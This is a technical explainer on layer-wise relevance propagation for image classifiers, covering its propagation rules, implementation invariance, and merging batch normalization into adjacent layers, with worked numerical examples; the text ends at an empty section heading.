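# Canonizing batch normalization, residual connections and pooling for layer-wise relevance propagation

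## How layer-wise relevance propagation works, and which layers complicate it

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for "rooster". LRP starts from that score and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it has assigned each pixel a number called its relevance. Relevance is positive for pixels that counted towards the rooster score and negative for those that counted against it. The numbers can be plotted over the photograph as a heatmap.

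*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP produces the whole heatmap in one backward pass, while methods that alter the input and measure the change in score need many runs of the network. However, as Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, LRP depends on the network's internal structure, so somebody has to design a suitable backward step for each kind of layer. The original rules suit layers that compute a weighted sum and then apply a simple activation function, but modern image networks also contain batch normalization, skip connections and pooling. One remedy is canonization, which rewrites the network into an equivalent one without the awkward layers.

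### The backward formula and conservation

A neuron $k$ in an ordinary layer takes the outputs $a_j$ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{jk}$, and adds a constant $b_k$, the bias:

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k).$$

The second step, the ReLU activation, sets negative sums to zero. A convolutional layer works the same way but reuses its weights at every position of the image, and each of its output maps is called a channel.

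LRP first sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to its score, before the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. It then moves down a layer with

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk} + b_k}\, R_k .$$

The fraction is the share of neuron $k$'s sum that came from neuron $j$. Neuron $k$ divides its relevance among its inputs in these proportions, and neuron $j$ adds up the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The same step repeats until the relevance reaches the pixels.

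If there are no biases, the shares of each neuron's relevance add up to one, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output score. This property, called conservation, is a weak requirement by itself. Bach and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose score is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The total is correct, but every input gets the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count against the prediction. LRP therefore also needs shares that reflect how each input contributed in the forward pass.

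Once $R_k$ is known, its split over the inputs does not depend on neuron $k$'s activation function, so relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. Bach and colleagues state that LRP applies directly to any layer of the form $x_k = g_k\big(\sum_j h_{jk}(x_j)\big)$, where a function is applied to a sum of terms that each depend on one input.

### Five rules on one neuron

The formula above is the basic rule, LRP-0. It gives useless values when its denominator is close to zero. For example, if a neuron's three contributions are 3, 1 and −3.9, they sum to 0.1, and an incoming relevance of 3 splits into 90, 30 and −117. These still sum to 3, so relevance is conserved. The other rules differ in how they handle such cases.

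A better-behaved neuron might receive activations 3, 1 and 2 over weights 1, 1 and −0.5, with no bias. The inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1, so the output is 3, and we assume the neuron's relevance is also 3.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| z-plus rule | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha-2 beta-1 rule | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 3 |
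| Gamma rule, γ = 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 3 |

The epsilon rule adds a small stabilizer to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, so that the fraction does not blow up when the sum is near zero. The stabilizer absorbs some relevance, here 0.6 out of 3, but in practice ε is usually far below 1 and the loss is smaller.

The z-plus rule, also known as alpha-1 beta-0, shares relevance in proportion to positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. The alpha-2 beta-1 rule keeps both but treats them as separate pools:

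$$R_j = \sum_k \left( 2\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^+} - \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^-} \right) R_k ,$$

where the superscripts pick out positive and negative parts. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with coefficients that sum to 1, so their beta is −1 here.) Because the rule normalizes each pool separately, it can inflate small effects. The third input in the example would still receive −3 if its contribution were −0.01 and the neuron's relevance stayed at 3, since it is the only negative input and takes the whole pool.

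The gamma rule replaces each weight $w$ by $w + \gamma w^+$, which increases positive weights and leaves negative ones unchanged. It equals LRP-0 at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches z-plus as $\gamma$ grows. Like the alpha-beta rules, it assumes that inputs are not negative. This is true after a ReLU but often false elsewhere, such as at the first layer, where standardized pixel values can have either sign.

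### What a bias does

If the same neuron has a bias of 1, its output rises to 4. If its relevance is also 4, LRP-0 sends 3, 1 and −1 to the inputs, a total of 3. The bias absorbs the remaining unit because it contributed a quarter of the sum and has no input to pass relevance to. With a bias of −1, the output and relevance are 2, the inputs again receive 3, 1 and −1, and the total grows from 2 to 3. In general, LRP-0 multiplies the neuron's relevance by $1 - b_k/z_k$, which is below one when the bias has the same sign as the sum $z_k$ and above one when the signs differ. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs if exact conservation matters.

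How much relevance leaks through the bias depends on the rule. The z-plus rule leaves a negative bias out of the denominator, so the neuron with bias −1 sends 1.5, 0.5 and 0 to its inputs and conserves its 2 units. A positive bias stays in the denominator and takes a share of the relevance, one fifth in the example. This would matter little in a network with small biases, but batch normalization adds a shift to nearly every layer.

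### Composites

Early work with LRP used one rule for the whole network. A composite instead assigns a rule to each layer according to its type or depth. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) makes the case for composites. Using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network gives the same heatmap as multiplying each pixel by the gradient of the score, and in deep networks gradients fluctuate so erratically that the heatmap looks like noise. Using alpha-beta rules in every layer gives clean heatmaps that barely change with the class. On an image with a dog and a cat, the explanations for "Bernese Mountain Dog" and "Tiger Cat" highlighted much the same areas.

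The usual compromise, called a composite, applies the epsilon rule (or LRP-0) in the fully connected layers near the output, an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and often a special rule at the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites on a VGG-16 network with ImageNet pictures and a CaffeNet with Pascal VOC pictures, measuring the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside the object's bounding box. Composites placed relevance on the object and separated classes better than using the same rule in every layer. The measure assumes that the network relies on the object and not the background, so they first covered one or the other and confirmed that hiding the object lowered the score more.

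That recipe does not suit every network. Samek and colleagues report that, for a network answering questions about images, using z-plus in all the image-processing layers worked better than a composite. They suggest trying z-plus in every hidden layer first on an unfamiliar ReLU network.

Two composites, EpsilonPlus and Alpha2-Beta1, recur in the experiments on canonization, and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) uses both. EpsilonPlus applies the z-plus rule to convolutional layers and the epsilon rule to fully connected layers. Alpha2-Beta1 differs only in using the alpha-2 beta-1 rule for convolutional layers. Neither composite includes a rule for batch normalization or addition.

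### Batch normalization

Batch normalization keeps the values in each channel on a stable scale while the network trains. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, did this by subtracting the mean of the current batch of training images, dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and then applying a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training the output for one image thus depends on the other images in the batch. At test time that would be undesirable, so the layer uses fixed statistics estimated over the training data:

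$$y = s\,(x - \mu) + \beta, \qquad s = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance of the channel, $c$ is the learned scale and $\beta$ is the learned shift. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Both $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are different from the beta and epsilon in the LRP rules. In a convolutional network, all positions in a channel share the same $\mu$, $\sigma^2$, $c$ and $\beta$.

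The layer can be written as $y = s x + (\beta - s\mu)$, a straight line with slope $s$ and intercept $\beta - s\mu$. Ioffe and Szegedy placed the layer between the weighted sum and the activation function. They dropped the preceding layer's bias because subtracting the mean cancels it, so the intercept serves as the bias.

LRP treats each unit of a batch normalization layer as a neuron with one input and a large bias. With scale $s = 0.5$, mean $\mu = 4$ and shift $\beta = 1$, an input of 6 contributes 3 and the bias contributes $-1$, so the output is 2. LRP-0 then turns an incoming relevance of 2 into 3. The original rules can be applied to such a layer, but they have only one input to assign relevance to, so the result depends on how they treat the bias.

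### Skip connections and pooling

A skip connection carries activations past one or more layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced ResNets, a residual block computes

$$y = F(x) + x ,$$

where $F$ stands for the layers that the skip connection bypasses and the addition runs element by element. A ReLU follows the addition. Where the block changes the number of channels, the skip path applies a linear projection to $x$ so that the shapes match. The rules could treat the sum as a neuron with two inputs of weight 1, but $F(x)$ can be negative and nearly cancel $x$, and a composite that assigns rules by layer type has no rule for a bare addition.

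DenseNets concatenate feature maps instead of adding them. As *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) describes, layer $\ell$ receives the stack $[x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}]$ of feature maps from all earlier layers of its block and adds its own $k$ channels to the stack, with $k = 32$ in the ImageNet models. Concatenation is harmless for LRP, since each channel's relevance goes back to the layer that produced it. The batch normalization right after it causes the difficulty, because it rescales channels from many layers.

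Pooling layers shrink feature maps. Average pooling replaces each window of, say, 2 × 2 positions with its mean, which is a weighted sum with constant weights of ¼. The rules therefore apply, but the original work leaves open which one a composite should use there. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in the window. This is not a weighted sum, so the basic formula gives no relevance shares, although Bach and colleagues include max pooling as a limiting case of generalized means.

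### The order of layers in four architectures

Whether one can merge a batch normalization layer into a neighbour depends on what stands next to it.

| Network | Order of layers | Skip connection | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | Conv → BN → ReLU | none | max pooling between stages |
| ResNet-18 | Conv → BN → ReLU → Conv → BN → add → ReLU | added | max pooling near the input, global average pooling at the end |
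| EfficientNet | Conv → BN → activation, twice; gate; Conv → BN → add | added where shapes match | global average pooling at the end |
| DenseNet | BN → ReLU → Conv 1×1 → BN → ReLU → Conv 3×3 → concatenate | concatenated | max pooling near the input, average pooling between blocks and at the end |

VGG, the oldest of the four, originally had no batch normalization, and the variant in the table adds it after each convolution. For residual blocks, *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), on a later variant of ResNet, states that batch normalization directly follows every convolution and a ReLU directly follows that, except at the end of the block, where the ReLU comes after the addition. In all three networks that normalize after the convolution, batch normalization applies an affine function directly to the convolution's weighted sum, so the two can be merged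 into one layer.

EfficientNet's blocks contain a squeeze-and-excitation gate, a small side network that multiplies each channel by a factor between 0 and 1. This product of two activations does not fit the form that LRP requires. Pahde and colleagues therefore give all the relevance to the channel and none to the gate, a rule that Samek and colleagues also recommend for the gates of recurrent networks.

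In a DenseNet, batch normalization comes before the convolution, with a ReLU between them that complicates merging the two. Merging the normalization into the preceding convolution is also difficult, because each convolution feeds many later layers, each with its own normalization. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), the journal version of the DenseNet paper, describes the transition between blocks as batch normalization, a 1 × 1 convolution and 2 × 2 average pooling. There is no ReLU between that convolution and the pooling, so this average pooling, unlike the one at the end of the network, can receive negative values.

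Some networks order these layers differently. The image encoder of the Relation Network, a model for answering questions about pictures, normalizes after the activation (Conv → ReLU → BN), so the natural place to merge the normalization is the next layer's weights. Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly give a general condition for any network in *To Fold or Not to Fold*. Roughly, every path backwards from the normalization layer, or every path forwards, must reach a layer with weights before it reaches an activation function.

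## What canonization is, and why one function can get different explanations

Canonization replaces a trained network $f$ with another network $g$ that gives the same output for every input,

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

but lacks the layers that LRP handles badly. Pahde and colleagues define it this way and call $g$ the canonical form. In the simplest case, $g$ is the original network with each batch normalization layer absorbed into the convolution next to it. The equality holds at test time, when batch normalization uses its stored statistics.

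Some rewrites add a layer instead of removing one. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) defines canonization more broadly, as any restructuring of a network into an equivalent one to which the established LRP rules apply. This includes inserting an explicit sum module where a ResNet adds its skip connection. The arithmetic stays the same, but the addition becomes a layer, so a composite can assign it a rule.

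Retraining a network without its batch normalization layers differs from canonization because it produces a different function. In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) trained two small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, one with batch normalization and one without. The first reached 99.24% accuracy and the second 99.03%, so they must disagree on some images, and a heatmap from one does not explain the other.

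Canonization also differs from approximation. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the network near one input. A canonized network gives the same output as the original for every input, up to rounding error, and anyone can check this by running both on the same images.

Instead of changing the network, one can write a new backward rule for the awkward layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends this approach with DynamicLRP, which applies rules for 47 primitive operations directly to the computation graph. This avoids a custom rewrite for every new architecture, but the relevance then depends on how the programmer wrote the graph.

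### Implementation invariance

LRP scores depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the function it computes. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) describes canonization as a way of exploiting this dependence. An explanation method that depended only on the function would return the same heatmap for $f$ and $g$, so canonization would not change its explanations.

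Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this dependence on implementation as a defect. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical explanations. They argue that an explanation assigns credit for the output to the input features, and that this task can be defined without reference to implementation. They also worry that a network with spare capacity could learn the same function with different weights, depending on how training started, and that its explanations would then differ for no good reason.

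Plain gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the same whichever intermediate quantities the network computes. Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image itself, so it satisfies the axiom too. So does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. LIME and SHAP also satisfy it, because they use only the network's outputs.

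In general, LRP can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. So can Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the alpha-1 beta-0 rule, and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences backwards. Sundararajan and colleagues explain this by saying that LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold. Their formula is a little misleading, because the rule does hold for a chain of single numbers, where the middle difference cancels. The problem arises when a neuron has several inputs, because the method must then divide one change among them, and the result can depend on where in the network it does so.

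Papers differ on whether Guided Backpropagation, which uses gradients but discards negative signals at each ReLU, is invariant. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) lists it among the methods that are not, while Pahde and colleagues group it with those that are. Each classification makes sense for a different case. Merging a batch normalization layer into a convolution leaves the ReLUs where they were, so Guided Backpropagation gives the same result before and after. But it can give different scores for two equivalent networks whose ReLUs are arranged differently.

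### Two implementations of one function

Pahde and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which Grégoire Montavon computed relevance for two implementations of the same function and got very different scores. This can happen with only two inputs.

Let $y = a_1$, written as a single layer with weights 1 and 0. At $a = (1, 1)$ the output is 1, and $a_1$ should get all the relevance. The same function can also take two steps:

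$$h_1 = a_1 + a_2, \qquad h_2 = a_2, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 .$$

Now $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is still 1. Only $h_1$ contributes positively to $y$, so the z-plus rule assigns it the whole unit of relevance, then splits that evenly between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The second input receives half, although changing it never changes $y$. The error grows with $a_2$, and at $a = (1, 9)$ the second input receives 0.9.

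LRP-0 sends 2 units to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$. The 2 units split into 1 for each input, and $a_2$ also receives −1 through $h_2$, so its total is zero.

| Rule | One layer: $a_1$, $a_2$ | Two layers: $a_1$, $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 0.91, 0 | 0.87, 0.04 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| z-plus rule | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With the gamma rule, the second input gets $\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$, which rises from zero at $\gamma = 0$ to one half as the rule approaches z-plus. The epsilon rule is nearly consistent, and the discrepancy disappears as ε shrinks.

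The alpha-2 beta-1 rule also fails to conserve relevance here. Both contributions to $h_1$ are positive, so the rule doubles its relevance and has no negative contributions to subtract. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the classical rule conserves relevance only if every neuron receives contributions of both signs, an assumption that earlier work left unstated. In one of its examples, a neuron with 12 units of relevance sends 24 to its inputs. It proposes using z-plus instead at neurons that don't receive both signs. With that repair, the rule gives $a_1$ all the relevance in the two-layer network at $(1, 1)$, but only because its fixed coefficients, 2 and −1, happen to equal the contributions of $h_1$ and $h_2$. At $(1, 2)$ the irrelevant input gets a third of the relevance.

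### Why LRP-0 agrees with itself

Take any two stacked linear layers, with weights $v_{jk}$ into the hidden neurons and $u_k$ from there to the output. Applying LRP-0 twice gives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j v_{jk}}{h_k}\cdot\frac{h_k u_k}{y}\,R_y = \frac{a_j \sum_k v_{jk} u_k}{y}\,R_y .$$

The hidden value $h_k$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels if it is not zero. This leaves LRP-0 applied to a single layer with weights $\sum_k v_{jk}u_k$, which are the weights of the merged layer. Biases change the values of $h_k$ and $y$ but don't affect the cancellation. Batch normalization at test time is a linear layer with a bias, so a network that uses LRP-0 throughout gets the same heatmap with or without merging its normalization layers.

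In ReLU networks, LRP-0 is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. This product depends only on the function the network computes, so LRP-0 is consistent for ReLU networks as well as linear stacks. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) notes that the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0$ is also equivalent to this product in networks with leaky ReLUs, which let a fraction of each negative value through.

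For the z-plus rule the calculation goes differently:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j v_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i v_{ik})^+}\cdot\frac{(h_k u_k)^+}{\sum_l (h_l u_l)^+}\,R_y .$$

The first denominator contains only the positive contributions to $h_k$, while $h_k$ is the net sum, so the two cancel only if no contribution is negative. The rule also discards negative terms before the paths through different hidden neurons are summed. In the example, $a_2$ reaches the output along one path with weight $+1$ and another with weight $-1$. Merging the layers sums these weights to zero, but when applied to the separate layers, the z-plus rule drops the negative path and keeps the positive one. If all the weights and activations are non-negative, the z-plus rule also gives the same explanation before and after merging.

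The same cancellation can ruin the heatmap of a real image classifier. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a test in which a VGG-19 network receives a grid of four pictures and each classification head is connected to only one of them. A correct explanation of a head's output therefore assigns no relevance to the other three. The experiment adds a linear layer before the first classification layer. Most of its neurons reproduce the original computation, but two others sum all the activations from the disconnected pictures, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. Their contributions cancel in the next layer, so the output does not change.

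The z-plus rule ignores the negative neuron. If the other positive contributions to a classification neuron total $P$ and the new positive neuron adds $S$, a fraction $S/(P+S)$ of the relevance goes to pictures that have no effect on the score. $S$ is large because it sums over every activation in those pictures, so nearly all the relevance goes to them. Training would be unlikely to produce this artificial network, but it shows that the error has no useful upper limit. Merging the extra layer into the next one would remove the error.

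### The argument for canonization

The case for canonization starts from the claim that an explanation should depend on what a network computes, not on how it is implemented. The LRP rules that people use in practice violate this, and the problem arises in ordinary networks when batch normalization follows a convolution. A single layer can compute exactly the same function as each such pair. If that layer is also the right one to explain, the pair should be merged before running LRP.

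One can reject the starting claim. Pahde and colleagues observe that propagation methods explain a prediction as a series of messages between neurons, so the explanation depends on the network's structure by design. This may suit someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer, since the two extra neurons in the altered VGG-19 do sum the other pictures before subtracting them again. But readers usually take a heatmap over pixels to show what the score depends on, and on that reading the relevance on the disconnected pictures is wrong.

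Invariance is also far from enough to make an explanation right, since a method that assigned zero to every pixel would be invariant. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on small images of digits. They have the same weights but multiply the same three matrices in a different order. Integrated Gradients gave identical explanations for both, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the change in the score when each pixel was removed in turn. The explanations from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two networks, and close to zero with the effect of removing pixels.

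When the layers are linear, the claim that the merged layer is the right one to explain has good support. No matter how someone factors a linear function into steps, multiplying the steps together gives the same weights and bias. The merged form is therefore unique, and its weights are the net effects of the inputs. None of the rules assigns relevance to an input with a net weight of zero. This also satisfies a separate axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, that a variable the function does not depend on should receive no relevance.

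### Many equivalent forms

The uniqueness ends at the first activation function. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ come out of a ReLU, so that neither is negative, and put a ReLU after each hidden neuron in the worked example:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a_1 + a_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, a_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 .$$

The new ReLUs always pass their inputs through unchanged, so $y$ still equals $a_1$. But the two layers are no longer adjacent, so the usual procedure does not merge them, and the z-plus rule still gives $a_2$ half the relevance. A special procedure could find ReLUs that never switch off, but there are many other ways to hide an equivalence.

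The counterexample that Sundararajan and colleagues use is harder to remove. It consists of two networks,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner expressions differ only when $x_1 < 1$, and both networks output zero there, so they compute the same function. At $(3, 1)$ both output 1. A version of LRP that shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions, but leaves biases out of the denominator to conserve the total, can still explain them differently. In $f$, the contributions are 3 and −1, and the inputs get relevance 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the bias has already reduced the first contribution to 2, so the inputs get 2 and −1. LRP-0 keeps the biases in the denominator and gives 3 and −1 for both networks, but these sum to 2 while the output is 1. Neither network has two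 linear layers in a row, so merging cannot turn one into the other, and there is no obvious reason to treat either as canonical.

Network canonization chooses a convention for certain layers, and LRP remains sensitive to implementation everywhere else. Canonization therefore does not produce a canonical form in the usual mathematical sense, a single representative that all equivalent objects share.

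*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* shows that, in feed-forward architectures whose layers never get wider, only two kinds of weight change always preserve the function: reordering the neurons within a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither affects LRP-0, z-plus or the gamma rule, because every contribution keeps its share of the total. The epsilon rule does change slightly under rescaling, since its stabilizer stays the same size while the sums around it grow or shrink. Individual networks can have other equivalents, but the larger discrepancies above come from a change of architecture, such as an extra layer or a ReLU in a different place. This gives some reassurance when comparing two training runs of one architecture, but less when comparing a network that has batch normalization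 with one that does not.

Attention layers multiply activations together, which makes the choice of a canonical form more arbitrary. You et al. consider $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24 and LRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its factors. Computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. Computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Neither grouping is better justified than the other. Treating the whole product as one operation would give 8 to each input. You et al. suggest similarly treating larger blocks of attention in transformers as single units, by analogy with merging batch normalization, but they did not implement this.

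Although the canonical form is a convention, it makes explanations easier to compare. Canonization puts VGG networks with and without batch normalization into the same form, convolutions followed by ReLUs, so differences between their heatmaps reflect the weights and not whether normalization is a separate layer. The LRP rules were also written for that form. In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, merging layers reduced a network to max pooling and convolutions with leaky ReLUs, so only two kinds of layer needed rules. The gamma rule still needed an extension because leaky ReLUs produce negative activations.

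Merged layers do not always suit the LRP rules. Guillemot and colleagues report a recommendation from earlier work that networks explained with LRP should have only zero or negative biases. Merging can violate this, because a batch normalization layer with a negative mean can have a positive intercept, which becomes part of the merged layer's bias. The premise that merged layers are the right ones to explain therefore rests partly on consistency and partly on how well the rules work on them, which needs to be tested in experiments.

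## Merging batch normalization into a neighbouring linear layer

At test time, a batch normalization layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another fixed number. The convolution or fully connected layer next to it can do both operations if we adjust its weights and bias. Guillemot and colleagues derived this adjustment for LRP, for normalization before or after the linear layer, and Pahde and colleagues worked through several architectures where the merge is difficult.

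### Normalization after the linear layer

VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet normalize the weighted sum of a convolution before the activation function. A neuron first computes $z = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$, and batch normalization turns this into $y = s(z - \mu) + \beta$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$y = s\Big(\sum_j a_j w_j + b - \mu\Big) + \beta = \sum_j a_j\,(s\,w_j) + \big[s(b-\mu)+\beta\big].$$

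This is again a weighted sum plus a constant, so a single layer with

$$w_j' = s\,w_j, \qquad b' = s(b-\mu)+\beta$$

computes the same output. In a convolutional layer, each output channel has its own $s$, $\mu$ and $\beta$, and $s$ multiplies the whole filter that produces the channel.

Take a neuron with activations $a = (1, 1)$, weights $w = (3, -1)$ and no bias, followed by a normalization with $s = 0.5$, $\mu = 4$ and $\beta = 1.5$. The weighted sum is 2, and the normalization turns it into $0.5\,(2-4)+1.5 = 0.5$. The merged weights are $(1.5, -0.5)$ and the merged bias is $0.5\,(0-4)+1.5 = -0.5$. The merged layer outputs $1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$, as before.

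If the neuron's relevance is also 0.5, LRP-0 on the merged layer assigns 1.5 to the first input, −0.5 to the second and −0.5 to the bias. The z-plus rule assigns 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second.

A positive $s$ scales all the neuron's weights equally, so the inputs' relative contributions stay the same, but the bias changes. Most networks of this kind have no bias in their convolutions, so the merged bias is $\beta - s\mu$. Its sign affects how relevance is distributed. With $\mu = 1$ instead of 4, the merged bias would be $+1$ and the output 2. The z-plus rule would then divide the relevance between the positive contribution of 1.5 and the bias of 1, and the bias would absorb 40% of it.

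A negative $s$ has a larger effect, and batch normalization can learn one. With $s = -0.5$, the merged weights are $(-1.5, 0.5)$, so the first input raises the convolution's weighted sum but lowers the output after batch normalization. The z-plus rule would assign relevance to the first input if applied to the convolution alone, but after merging it assigns relevance to the second, which raises the output.

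### Normalization before the linear layer

Other networks normalize the inputs of a linear layer. Each input $x_j$ then has its own scale $s_j$, mean $\mu_j$ and shift $\beta_j$, and the pair computes

$$y = \sum_j w_j\big[s_j(x_j-\mu_j)+\beta_j\big] + b = \sum_j (s_j w_j)\,x_j + \Big[b + \sum_j w_j(\beta_j - s_j\mu_j)\Big].$$

The merged weight is $s_j w_j$, so merging increases the weights of inputs with a large scale relative to the others. The shifts, multiplied by the original weights, add up to a single term in the bias.

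Suppose the input is $x = (1, 3)$, with scales $(0.5, 1)$, means $(3, 1)$, no shifts, weights $(1, 1)$ and no bias. The normalized inputs are −1 and 2, so the output is 1. The merged weights are $(0.5, 1)$ and the merged bias is $-1.5 - 1 = -2.5$, so the merged layer also outputs $0.5 + 3 - 2.5 = 1$.

In the original linear layer, the first input contributes −1 because its value of 1 is below the channel's average of 3. In the merged layer it contributes +0.5, because the subtraction of the average has moved into the bias. The z-plus rule gives this input no relevance in the original layer and a seventh of the relevance in the merged one. Both results are defensible, since the original layer measures an input against its average and the merged layer against zero. The merged layer suits the z-plus and gamma rules better, though, because its inputs usually come straight from a ReLU and so are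 not negative.

DenseNets put a ReLU between the normalization and the convolution, so they need an extra step before this formula applies.

### Padding

A padded convolution surrounds its input with a border, usually of zeros, so that the output does not shrink. Padding does not complicate the merge when the normalization comes after the convolution, since the scale and shift act on the finished output. When the normalization comes first, the network pads the feature map after normalizing it, so the border zeros never receive the shift. A merged layer with one bias per channel adds the shift at every position, as if the border had received it too.

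The appendix of Pahde and colleagues has a small example. The normalization leaves the scale alone and adds 1. The convolution has a 2 × 2 filter of ones, no bias, and a border of zeros one pixel wide. For the input

$$x = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\2&3&4\\3&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

the output has 4 × 4 positions. It is the sum of what the filter gives on the padded $x$ and a bias that depends on the position. The top two rows are

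$$\begin{pmatrix}2&5&7&4\\5&12&16&9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3&5&3\\3&8&12&7\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&2&2&1\\2&4&4&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the bias in the bottom two rows is the mirror image. In the middle, the filter covers four real positions and collects four shifts. At a corner it covers one real position and three zeros, so it collects one. A single bias of 4 would be right at the four central positions and wrong at the other twelve. The top left corner would come out as 5, not 2.

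To get the correct bias, one fills each channel of a feature map the size of $x$ with that channel's constant $\beta - s\mu$ and runs the map through the original convolution. Standard convolutional layers store only one bias per channel, so the merged layer needs custom code. The bias map also depends on the input size, so a map computed for small images does not fit larger ones.

The merged layer can keep a single bias if it pads each channel with $\mu - \beta/s$, the value that the normalization would have turned into zero. In the example this value is −1, and the top left corner correctly becomes $1 - 3 + 4 = 2$. This makes the explanation worse, though, because the border now holds nonzero values and LRP-0 assigns relevance to positions outside the feature map. With zero padding and a bias map, the border receives no relevance.

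Guillemot and colleagues describe a more general construction, which they did not test. They rewrite the convolution as a fully connected layer, where every output position has its own bias, and then apply the formulas above. They meant it for normalizations whose fixed parameters vary across the image, but it also handles the padding problem. However, the layer's weight matrix can be very large. A 2 × 2 filter on a 5 × 5 image becomes a matrix with 400 entries, 64 of them non-zero. For a layer with 64 channels in and out on a 56 × 56 feature map, the matrix would have about 40 billion entries.

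### When only some inputs are normalized

The image encoder of the Relation Network has four blocks and normalizes after the ReLU. Pahde and colleagues merge each of the first three batch normalizations into the convolution at the start of the next block. The fourth feeds a fully connected layer, and most of that layer's input has not passed through batch normalization.

The Relation Network answers questions such as whether two objects have the same shape, so it examines the positions of its feature map in pairs. For each pair, the fully connected layer receives 180 numbers:

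| Columns | Content | Rescale? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | image features at the first position | yes |
| 24–25 | coordinates of the first position | no |
| 26–49 | image features at the second position | yes |
| 50–51 | coordinates of the second position | no |
| 52–179 | encoded question | no |

Only 48 of the 180 columns of the weight matrix may change. Both positions come from the same feature map, so the same 24 scales apply to both sets of columns. Each shift enters the bias twice, once through each position's weights:

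$$b' = b + \sum_{j=0}^{23}\big(w_j + w_{26+j}\big)(\beta_j - s_j\mu_j).$$

Rescaling the question columns as well would change the network's answers. In any architecture that joins normalized features to other inputs before a linear layer, only the columns that multiply the normalized features should be rescaled. A program that only looks for neighbouring layers cannot identify those columns.

### Merging in software

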